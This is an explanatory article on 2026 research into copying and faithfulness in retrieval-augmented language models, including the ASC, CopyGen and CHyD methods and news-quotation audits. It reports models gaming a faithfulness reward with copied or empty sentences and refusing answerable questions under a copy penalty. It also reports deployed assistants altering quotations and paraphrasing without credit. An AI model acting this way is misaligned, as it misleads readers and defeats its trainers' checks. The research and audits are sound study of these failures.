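Pham and colleagues (October 2026) examined what a model learns when its reward depends only on the share of supported sentences. The prompt told the model to answer "in your own words", so copying already violated its instructions.

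The training used GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each question, the model writes eight answers and the checker scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that take a few sentences to answer. Copy share is the percentage of an answer's words that fall in runs of five or more copied from the passages, so it is usually much lower than copy coverage. An empty sentence is one the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" when the question is about a song. The last column is the percentage of known correct short answers that appeared in the model's responses.

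| Training | Score | Copy share | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

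Plain GRPO raised the faithfulness score almost to its maximum but made the answers much worse. Copying almost doubled, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% of answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Short copied answers were the safest way to pass the checker, and the reward did not measure whether they answered the question.

A model can also exploit the reward without copying. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, its copy share fell from 45.5 to 4.6, and it mostly wrote sentences like "A film was made." It scored 99.8 but included the correct answer only 0.5% of the time.

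DPO also increased copying. Even when both answers in each training pair copied almost equally, the copy share rose from 38.8 to 44.9. The model evidently learned that staying close to the passages was safer.

### Why penalties moved the problem elsewhere

A KL penalty penalizes the model for drifting from the original model's probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Anchored Decoding. It kept Qwen's copying at the original level, but Qwen refused more than twice as many questions and wrote more empty sentences. On ELI5 and ExpertQA, whose questions need longer explanations, the two Qwen models refused between 44% and 76% of questions. The two Llama models copied more instead.

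A stronger penalty would probably not have solved this. In theory, training with a KL penalty of strength β ends with each answer's probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(R/β)

At the RAGTruth error rates, an answer with 70% copied sentences scores 0.072 higher than one with no copied sentences. With β = 0.04, the strength used, this difference would multiply the likelihood of the first answer relative to the second by e^(0.072/0.04), or about 6. Raising β to 0.4 would cut the factor to 1.2 but weaken every other effect of the reward to the same extent, including any real improvement in accuracy. No value of β would make the model prefer accurate authored sentences to copied ones.

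The copy penalty subtracts λ times the copy share from the reward. Pham and colleagues set λ to the gap s_c − s_a, measured separately for each model, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B. By their formula, this roughly cancels the benefit of copying, so the model can improve only s_a. Qwen improved it by avoiding anything the checker might reject, declining 64.5% of questions on ASQA and about 95% on ELI5. According to a language model's review of the refusals across all the tests, the passages at least partly answered 47% of the refused questions.

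The copy penalty did less harm to Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over five question sets, it cut the copy share from 38.0 to 15.5 and raised refusals only from 4.7% to 7.0%. But answers became about a fifth shorter, and on ASQA they included 28% of the correct answers, down from 35%. The researchers tried only one penalty strength λ per model, so a smaller λ might have done better, but they doubt that tuning would fix a reward that credits any sentence the checker can't reject.

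They trace part of the problem to GRPO itself, which gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In samples from the untrained models, they found that GRPO would have raised the probability of 72.0% of copied sentences, 75.5% of supported, informative sentences that the models wrote themselves, and 58.8% of empty ones. The algorithm therefore barely distinguishes a sentence that the model wrote well from one it copied.

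### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes what GRPO rewards and what it compares. Each sentence has to pass three tests to earn credit:

- It must be authored, not copied.
- It must say something the question doesn't already say. The checker reads the question in place of the passages, and the sentence fails if the checker accepts it.
- The passages must support it.

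For a sentence that passes the first two tests, the credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, or 0 if p is 0.5 or less

A sentence at p = 0.6 receives a reward of 0.26, one at p = 0.9 receives 0.85, and only one at p = 1 receives 1. A simple pass mark would reward all three equally. Sentences that fail any test receive no reward.

ASC then calculates the advantage by sentence. It pools all the sentences from the eight answers and compares each sentence's credit with the pool's average:

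advantage = (credit − average credit) / standard deviation

For example, suppose the model writes two answers to the ferry question, each with two sentences. The checker rates the sentence about the cost at p = 0.9.

| Answer | Sentence | Credit | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers pulled it from the route in March after finding cracks in both propeller shafts. | 0 (copied) | +1 | −0.58 |
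| 1 | The Tolsay ferry needed repairs. | 0 (empty) | +1 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Brae Line, which runs the ferry, put the repairs at £3.4 million, roughly double the first estimate. | 0.85 | −1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | The ferry was back in service after eight weeks. | 0 (unsupported) | −1 | −0.58 |

The first answer gets a perfect faithfulness score. The second gets 0.5 because the ferry was away for eleven weeks. GRPO would therefore encourage the copied and empty sentences and discourage the useful sentence about the cost, whereas ASC encourages only the useful one.

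A sentence that fails a test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, which is negative if any sentence earned credit. Cutting a sentence or refusing to answer doesn't raise the advantage of the rest of the answer, though it can under GRPO. The method needs no additional model, only one more call to the checker for each authored sentence.

### How well it worked

The researchers trained two Qwen and two Llama models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested the models on those two datasets and three others. Every method in the table except "None" used the same KL penalty. The sentence reward scores each sentence separately, as ASC does, but gives credit for any supported sentence, including copied and empty ones. All figures are averages over the five datasets. The error rate is the percentage of authored sentences that the passages don't support,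 according to a separate model not used in training.

| Model and training | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, faithfulness score | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
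| Qwen3.5-9B, ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 17.9 | 1.1 | 38.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness score | 12.5 | 1.1 | 41.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copy penalty | 12.2 | 1.4 | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentence reward | 10.7 | 1.0 | 42.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ASC | 10.9 | 1.6 | 24.8 | 0.7 |

Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC cut the error rate by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. The other methods cut the error rate by 31% to 36%, but usually did so by copying more, writing less or refusing. ASC copied less than the untrained model in every combination. On ASQA, the share of correct answers it included stayed within one percentage point of the untrained model's level or rose slightly.

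Each ablation on Qwen3.5-9B changed one part of ASC. Removing the copying test raised the copy share to 33.3, higher than before training. Removing the test for empty sentences raised the error rate on ExpertQA from 3.7% to 7.5%. With GRPO's whole-answer advantage, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences, but its error rate rose on four of the five sets. Replacing the graded credit with a simple pass mark raised the error rate on all five.

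People also found fewer errors after training, though the improvement was smaller than the automatic judge measured. Two annotators compared sentences by Llama 3.1 8B on 250 ELI5 questions without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a 25% reduction. The automatic judge measured a 38% reduction for the same model on ELI5.

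Whole answers improved less clearly. The annotators preferred ASC's answer to the untrained model's in 22 of 75 pairs, preferred the untrained model's in 12, and called the rest ties. Two language models judged about 5,400 pairs and rated ASC and the untrained model about equal. Neither preferred any of the other trained versions to the untrained model. ASC was the only method here that made the models' own sentences more reliable without making the answers worse, but readers might not notice much difference.

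### What Authored-Sentence Credit leaves unsolved

Close paraphrases can still pass the copying test. In one example, the untrained Qwen model wrote that Linux is "very much like UNIX" and had become "increasingly popular over the last several years", closely following a web page. By the five-word rule, 11 of the sentence's 21 words count as copied, just enough to fail. After ASC training, the model wrote that Linux was "very similar to UNIX" and had "gained significant popularity over the last several years". Now 10 of the 21 words count, so the sentence passes, although a publisher would see little difference.

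The researchers looked for signs that ASC had taught the models to exploit this gap and found few. Models trained with ASC wrote fewer near-copies than untrained ones in 17 of the 20 combinations, and fewer authored sentences fell just below the copying threshold. But by the median measure, the authored sentences were as close to the passages as before, so ASC reduced verbatim copying without teaching the models to paraphrase more freely.

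It also left a good deal of verbatim copying. The copy share fell by about a fifth for the Qwen models and by 35% to 39% for the Llama models, so 22% to 25% of the words were still in copied runs of five or more words. A developer enforcing a strict limit would still need a filter, and these averages don't show how long the longest run was in any one answer.

ASC also made the models less willing to refuse when they should. Most of the untrained model's refusals were correct, because the passages didn't contain an answer. ASC's models answered most of those questions anyway, and a judge preferred ASC's answer in only 32% of 181 such cases. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with training that rewards justified refusals.

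The largest model they trained had 9 billion parameters, and most of the competing methods had only one training run per model. Larger models make fewer errors in their own sentences, which would narrow the gap between s_c and s_a and weaken the incentive to copy. Some incentive would remain as long as copied sentences were even slightly safer.

### Why both papers can be right

Long and colleagues recommend more copying and Pham and colleagues recommend less, but their results are compatible because they targeted different terms in the formula R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a). Long and colleagues raised the score mainly by increasing ρ, the share of copied sentences, and counted a copied sentence as a success. Pham and colleagues tried to raise s_a, the reliability of the sentences that the model writes itself, and gave no credit for copied ones.

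Copying also suits some tasks better than others. FaithEval and ConFiQA mostly test whether a model will accept an answer in the passage even if the model has learned otherwise, and copying the relevant sentence works well for that. ELI5 and ExpertQA ask for explanations that may not appear in any single passage. One sentence in the *Herald* story gives the reason for the ferry's withdrawal, so a model could answer that question by copying it. A question about whether island ferries had become less reliable would require comparing several articles, and there would be little to copy.

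Differences in what the training rewarded also help explain why CopyPasteLLM's answers didn't collapse as plain GRPO's did. Its median answer had 126 tokens, compared with 199 for a model told to rely strictly on its passages. Long and colleagues filtered CopyPasteLLM's training examples for relevance and fluency and, where possible, attached the correct answer, while Pham and colleagues' plain GRPO rewarded only supported sentences. The collapse is therefore evidence against rewarding support alone, but it doesn't show that copying itself makes answers short or useless.

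Training a model for accuracy can increase copyright risk. CopyPasteLLM's median copy density was 10.5, about four times that of the model told to rely on its passages, and a density that high usually means long copied runs. A hospital searching its own guidelines may accept this, because a changed dose is worse than a copied sentence. A news search service would have more reason to use ASC, because the publishers object to the copied sentences themselves.

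Neither study tested its method on the other's problem. Long and colleagues did not score authored sentences separately, so their results don't show whether CopyPasteLLM became more accurate when it had to use its own words. Pham and colleagues did not use passages that contradict what a model has learned, so it is unclear whether a model trained with ASC would report a surprising fact correctly in its own words or repeat what it learned earlier.

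## Exact quotation, paraphrase and honesty

An answer can quote a few words from a source and paraphrase the rest. The five-word version of the ferry answer quoted the *Tolsay Herald* only for "about twice the first estimate", which does the newspaper little harm and gives the reader a phrase to check.

Quotation is most useful where a small change of wording would change the meaning, as with a hedge, an accusation or the terms of a contract. The *Herald*'s warning that winter sailings "may still be cut" is worth quoting because of the word "may". The fact that the ferry spent eleven weeks in dry dock can be paraphrased freely as long as the number stays right.

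Quoted words have to be correct because readers take quotation marks to mean that the wording is exact. A language model writes quotations the same way it writes the rest of its answer. The retrieved passage makes the right words likely, but the model may still substitute a common phrase that is at least as natural, such as "the original estimate" for "the first estimate". Rewarding faithfulness in training probably does little to prevent this, since a checker that judges meaning would accept either phrase.

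### Drifting and running on

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested how well models copy when someone asks them to. (They are a different group from the developers of BloomScrub.) Their benchmark, published in October 2026, has four tasks:

- extracting requested clauses from company contracts, with headings and numbering intact, and returning them in JSON, a structured data format
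- finding a detail such as an experimental procedure in a scientific paper and returning the passage
- explaining a piece of Python code briefly and then reproducing it
- reproducing a long random string that looks like an encryption key

The table gives the percentage of answers that match the target exactly, ignoring blank lines and stray spaces. The first four rows are averages over three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B). CopyGen is the researchers' own method.

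| Model | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Small models with CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Small models, fine-tuned | 95.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Small models, fine-tuned, with CopyGen | 95.3 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.3 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
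| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.8 | 80.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 82.5 |

The models made two main kinds of error. One was drifting, or replacing a token in the middle of a copied span with a plausible alternative, such as "Ipv" for "IPv" in one random string. The other was running past the end of the requested text. Asked to quote what the *Herald* reported about the cost of the repairs, a model that drifted might write "about twice the original estimate". A model that ran on might copy the cost correctly and continue with "and warned that winter sailings may still be cut". Drifting mostly harms the reader, who gets a false quotation, while running on reproduces more of the publisher's text than the answer needs.

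The low scores on contracts exaggerate the difficulty of copying. Fine-tuning on 658 examples raised the small models' scores from 13.7% to 95.0%, so much of their difficulty was probably in knowing which headings and numbers to include and how to fit them into JSON. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model tested, copied 99.2% of the random strings correctly but only 77.2% of the passages from papers. This suggests that it reproduces characters very well but has more trouble finding where a passage begins and ends. The researchers didn't test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

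The spans were also much longer than the quotations a news answer needs, which makes errors more likely. If a model copied each token correctly 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a 140-token span entirely right in 50% of attempts and a ten-token quotation in 95%. Limiting the length of quotations can therefore make them more accurate and reduce how much the answer copies.

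### When to copy, how far, and when to stop

CopyGen adds three small trained networks to a model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. They divide copying into three decisions:

1. **When to copy.** At each step, a program finds the longest ending of the answer so far that also appears in the source. If that ending has at least five tokens, the first network decides whether to switch to copying.
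2. **How far to copy.** The second network proposes a number of tokens to take from the source. On the scientific papers, the median proposal for Qwen3-8B was 197 tokens.
3. **When to stop.** The program runs the proposed tokens through the model one by one and keeps them until one fails a test. The median length it kept on the papers was 140 tokens.

The test compares the logit of the source's next token with the highest logit of any other token:

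margin = logit(source token) − highest logit of any other token

The third network adds a correction b, between −8 and 8, and the token passes if margin + b is above zero. Correct copying usually has a large positive margin, so the correction makes no difference. When a model drifts from the source, the right token typically has a margin slightly below zero. When it copies past the point where the quotation should end, the next source token has a margin slightly above zero.

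Suppose a model has copied "repairs cost £3.4 million, about twice the" from a source whose next word is "first". The model gives "first" a logit of 14.0 and "original" 14.3. The margin is −0.3, so the model alone would write "original". A correction of +1 raises the margin to 0.7, and the model writes "first". After "estimate", the source continues with a comma. The model gives the comma 12.4 and a closing quotation mark 12.1, a margin of +0.3, so it would keep copying on its own. A correction of −1 lowers the margin to −0.7, and the model closes the quotation.

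No fixed correction could remove both errors, because one margin has to rise and the other has to fall. When Zhang and colleagues added 1 to every margin, Qwen3-8B's average on contracts, papers and code rose only from 58.0% to 59.5%, whereas the trained network raised it to 72.9%.

Across all four tasks, CopyGen raised the small models' exact matches from 51.9% to 70.3%, a relative gain of about 35%. It also made them about 15 times as fast, because the program can add a whole accepted run of text to the answer at once. The speed-up was closer to six times in the faster software that companies use to serve models. Fine-tuning alone improved accuracy more, and CopyGen added about 4% to that. The networks transferred poorly to contracts. After training only on papers and code, they left Qwen3-8B's contract score unchanged at 16.3%.

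CopyGen would do little for the ferry answer because it can't begin until the model has written at least five tokens of the quotation unaided, and by then "about twice the first estimate" is nearly complete. It suits long clauses and blocks of code, where the user usually has a right to the text. The researchers acknowledge that better copying could also reproduce copyrighted or private material, and they recommend combining CopyGen with permission checks.

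### Quotations that have to match the source

Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took a stricter approach in September 2026. Some of them work for a subsidiary of Airbus, and their main concern was aircraft maintenance, where a technician has to follow the approved manual to the letter. Their method, constrained hybrid decoding (CHyD), lets a model write freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which marks the start of a quotation. From then on, the program allows only two kinds of token:

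- a token that extends the quotation so that the whole of it still appears, unbroken, in at least one retrieved passage
- a closing bracket, which returns the model to free writing

Every other token gets a probability of zero. If the model has written "[about twice the", it can only add "first", because the *Herald* passage contains no other continuation. CHyD does the reverse of MemFree, which forbids the tokens that would complete a copied run.

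The researchers counted how many quoted spans appeared word for word in the passages. When models wrote their own quotations between brackets, 84% were exact for Llama 3.1 8B, 64% for Mistral Nemo and 87% for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four sets of questions. With CHyD, the figures were 100%, 98.5% and 100%. The worst result without CHyD was 37%, for Mistral Nemo on medical questions. CHyD's remaining failures seem to have come from tokens that join the bracket to the next letter, such as "[S", which the program didn't recognize as the start of a quotation.

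One of the misquotations concerned a new American hiring rule for air traffic controllers. The source described a test "open to anyone irrespective of experience". Without CHyD, Qwen3 quoted this as "anyone in the general public", which is close in meaning but not the source's wording.

CHyD guarantees that the quoted words are in the source, but the model still chooses which words to quote. With CHyD, the share of quotations that exactly matched the reference answer barely changed for Llama (20% to 21%) and Qwen (33% both times), and rose from 24% to 28% for Mistral. A correct quotation can also appear in a false sentence. For example, a model could write that the ferry "returned to service" in March, when engineers withdrew it that month. Answers take about three seconds on average with CHyD, compared with about one and a half without it.

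CHyD doesn't limit the length of a quotation, so a model could open a bracket and copy the whole *Herald* story. A developer could add a limit by allowing only the closing bracket after, say, ten words. If CHyD is combined with a copying filter, the filter has to exempt marked quotations, or it could cut them short. For example, in the quotation "after finding cracks in both propeller shafts", a six-word MemFree filter would forbid "propeller" and CHyD would allow only "propeller" or the closing bracket, so the quotation would end at "both".

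Developers who can't change how a model picks its tokens can still check each quotation against the retrieved passages after the model has written it. But the system then has to correct any misquotation, remove its quotation marks or drop the sentence.

### Four ways a limit can mislead

Here, an answer is dishonest if it gives the reader a false idea of what a source said, whose words they are reading, or why the system declined to answer. A limit on copying can cause any of these. The table shows how each might look in the ferry case.

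| Effect of the limit | Example answer | What misleads the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Altered words inside quotation marks | The *Herald* reported that engineers acted "after finding cracks in both drive shafts". | The *Herald* wrote "propeller shafts". |
| Close paraphrase with no credit | Engineers took it off the route in March after discovering cracks in both propeller shafts. | The account is the *Herald*'s, lightly reworded. |
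| A lost qualification | Winter sailings will be cut. | The operator warned only that they may be. |
| A refusal with a false reason | I couldn't find any reports about the ferry. | The system found one and would not repeat its wording. |

Researchers have counted misquotations in real products, but they have only partly measured close paraphrase and errors in rewording. Claims about refusals that give false reasons so far rest on argument.

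### Misquotation in news answers

A filter that ignores quotation marks will alter quotations by design, just as MemFree produced misspelled words. The effect on quotations in ordinary RAG answers is unknown, because Wei and colleagues' tests did not score quotations separately. The best evidence on how often real assistants misquote comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC.

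Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers and found a significant issue in 45%. BBC/EBU guidance for developers describes a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20%.

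Direct quotations appeared in 1,053 of the answers, and 12% of those answers had significant errors in the quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. Some quotations were apparently invented, like the articles in the Cohere case but on a smaller scale. Others were accurate but attributed to the wrong speaker. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, even though the source it cited named her.

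The altered quotations are the most relevant to copying limits. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham under the heading "Key Quotes". Graham had spoken of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation", but Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation" and kept the quotation marks. Both texts were in English, so translation can't explain the change. In another answer, Perplexity reported that the EU's membership criteria "remain unmet" by Türkiye, but the European Parliament had said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation".

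The Birmingham quotation looks just like what a system would produce if it reworded a passage to avoid copying but kept the quotation marks. It also looks like ordinary drift from the source's wording. The EBU had no access to the assistants' instructions or filters, so its study measures how often assistants misquote but can't show whether a limit on copying caused any of the errors.

According to Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, an earlier BBC study found that 13% of the quotations that assistants took from BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the article. The EBU's figure is a share of answers rather than quotations, so comparing the two doesn't show whether quotation improved. The two rounds can be compared more directly on the answers that BBC journalists assessed. The share of those answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share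 with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%.

The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). All four assistants have changed since the test, so the 12% may no longer hold. More recent audits have looked at other failures, and Jordaan reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) that chatbots can get the facts right and still go wrong on context and judgement.

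### Unmarked paraphrase and lost qualifications

A model that swaps a few words to stay within a quotation limit may leave no sign of where the sentence came from. NPR, the American public broadcaster, complained that Perplexity's explanation of why Zelensky doesn't wear suits did not separate direct quotations from paraphrases. NPR called this misleading and said it could count as plagiarism.

Leaving out the source also makes it harder for readers to judge how much to believe. The *Herald* attributes the cost of the repairs to the ferry's operator, which has its own reasons for choosing a figure. An answer that says only that repairs cost about double the first estimate presents the company's statement as established fact.

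Pham and colleagues measured how closely their models' own sentences followed the passages. Finding out whether readers mistake such sentences for the system's own conclusions would take an experiment with people.

Rewording can also remove a qualification. In an example in the EBU study from Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but the source had suggested a lack of "preparation". RTVE called the difference "a very relevant nuance". In a British example, Gemini wrote that a coming ban on disposable vapes would make it illegal to buy them, but the law would apply to their sale and supply. Two cases don't show how often this happens, and the EBU did not count lost qualifications separately.

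An audit of Google's AI Overviews gives a much larger sample of how reworded answers compare with their sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%, and for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions. A language model divided the Overviews into single factual claims, and the same model compared each claim with the text of the pages that the Overview cited. This gave 98,020 judgements:

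| Result | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim | 84.6 |
| The cited pages support it only in broader or less direct terms | 4.4 |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0 |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7 |
| The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4 |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers class as unsupported. Two people checked a sample of 100 judgements and agreed with 98, including all 60 about unsupported claims.

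The researchers label the largest group of failures "omitted", meaning that the Overview made a claim missing from the cited pages. One Overview, for example, said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on the website AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned. The figure doesn't measure how often an Overview left out a warning or condition that was in its sources.

The audit would miss many lost qualifications because it splits an answer into separate claims and checks whether the sources support each one. "Repairs to the Tolsay ferry cost £3.4 million" would pass, although it omits that the figure came from the operator. A changed qualification is easier to catch when it contradicts the source. "Winter sailings will be cut" should fail, because the *Herald* reports only that they may be. A real example is the claim that the Artemis II mission "orbits the Moon", when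 a cited page explained that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The true rate of unsupported claims may also be below 11.0%. The program didn't read the videos and social media posts that some Overviews cited, and if those supported every doubtful claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures had often changed by the time the program collected the pages. But readers can't easily spot the errors that remain, because Overviews present supported and unsupported claims in the same way.

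Google does not publish the instructions behind its Overviews, and the audit didn't measure copying, so it can't show whether a limit on copying caused any of the errors. A direct test would give the same model the same passages with and without a limit, and have people check the answers for missing conditions, hedges and attributions. The BloomScrub tests came closest to this, but their rewriting model had no source to consult.

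### Refusals that give the wrong reason

A system that refuses because of a copying rule should say so. If it claims that it found nothing or can't open the article, the reader may conclude that no report exists. A reader who gets the true reason can go to the *Herald* directly.

The available figures cover refusals but not the reasons given for them. The EBU recorded 17 refusals among 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the first BBC round. It also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Refusals of any kind have become rare on ordinary news questions, but they are probably more common when a user asks for a text itself, as in the tests with copyright notices.

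Some training methods may also lead models to give false reasons for refusing. Pham and colleagues' models refused many questions that the passages at least partly answered, and it would have been wrong to blame those refusals on the passages. The models were reacting to a faithfulness reward, sometimes combined with a penalty for copying, so the finding supports this concern only indirectly.

BloomScrub's fixed reply, that it is unable to respond, gives no false reason but isn't very helpful. A better reply would name the source, give the facts and refuse only to reproduce the wording: "The *Tolsay Herald* has reported on this. I can't reproduce the article, but engineers found cracks in the propeller shafts, and the repairs cost £3.4 million, according to the operator." This answers the question and stays within any reasonable copying limit.

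### The case for limits

Unlimited copying can also mislead readers. The copied ferry answer repeats 29 words of a reporter's work as if the system had written them, which misrepresents their origin more clearly than a loose paraphrase would. NPR's complaint about missing quotation marks applies equally to exact and near copies.

Exact wording can also become false when it is repeated after time has passed. "The Tolsay ferry returned to service on Tuesday" is accurate in the *Herald* but misleading in an answer written a month later. The EBU study found that Copilot told a user that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. An honest answer would have had to depart from the source's wording by changing the tense and adding the date.

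A limit on verbatim reproduction also does not have to cause any of the four failures. Journalists often paraphrase without deceiving readers because they name the source and keep the conditions attached to a claim. A rule that restricts unmarked copying but allows short, checked quotations encourages a model to use quotation marks and name the source.

Credit may benefit the AI company as well as the publisher. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports survey findings that people's trust in AI answers depends on the news organizations the answers cite. But credit could hurt the publisher if the answer is wrong. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, so a publisher might prefer not to be credited when a quotation is false.

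The argument that quotation limits send readers to the source is weaker. In theory, a short quotation leaves more of the article to read, and OpenAI told the BBC that ChatGPT helps users discover publishers' work through summaries, quotes, links and attribution. But only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*), and people may overstate how often they do.

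Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%, with no gain in users' satisfaction. The experiment compared having an Overview with not having one, so it doesn't show whether an Overview with less copied text would have reduced clicks by less.
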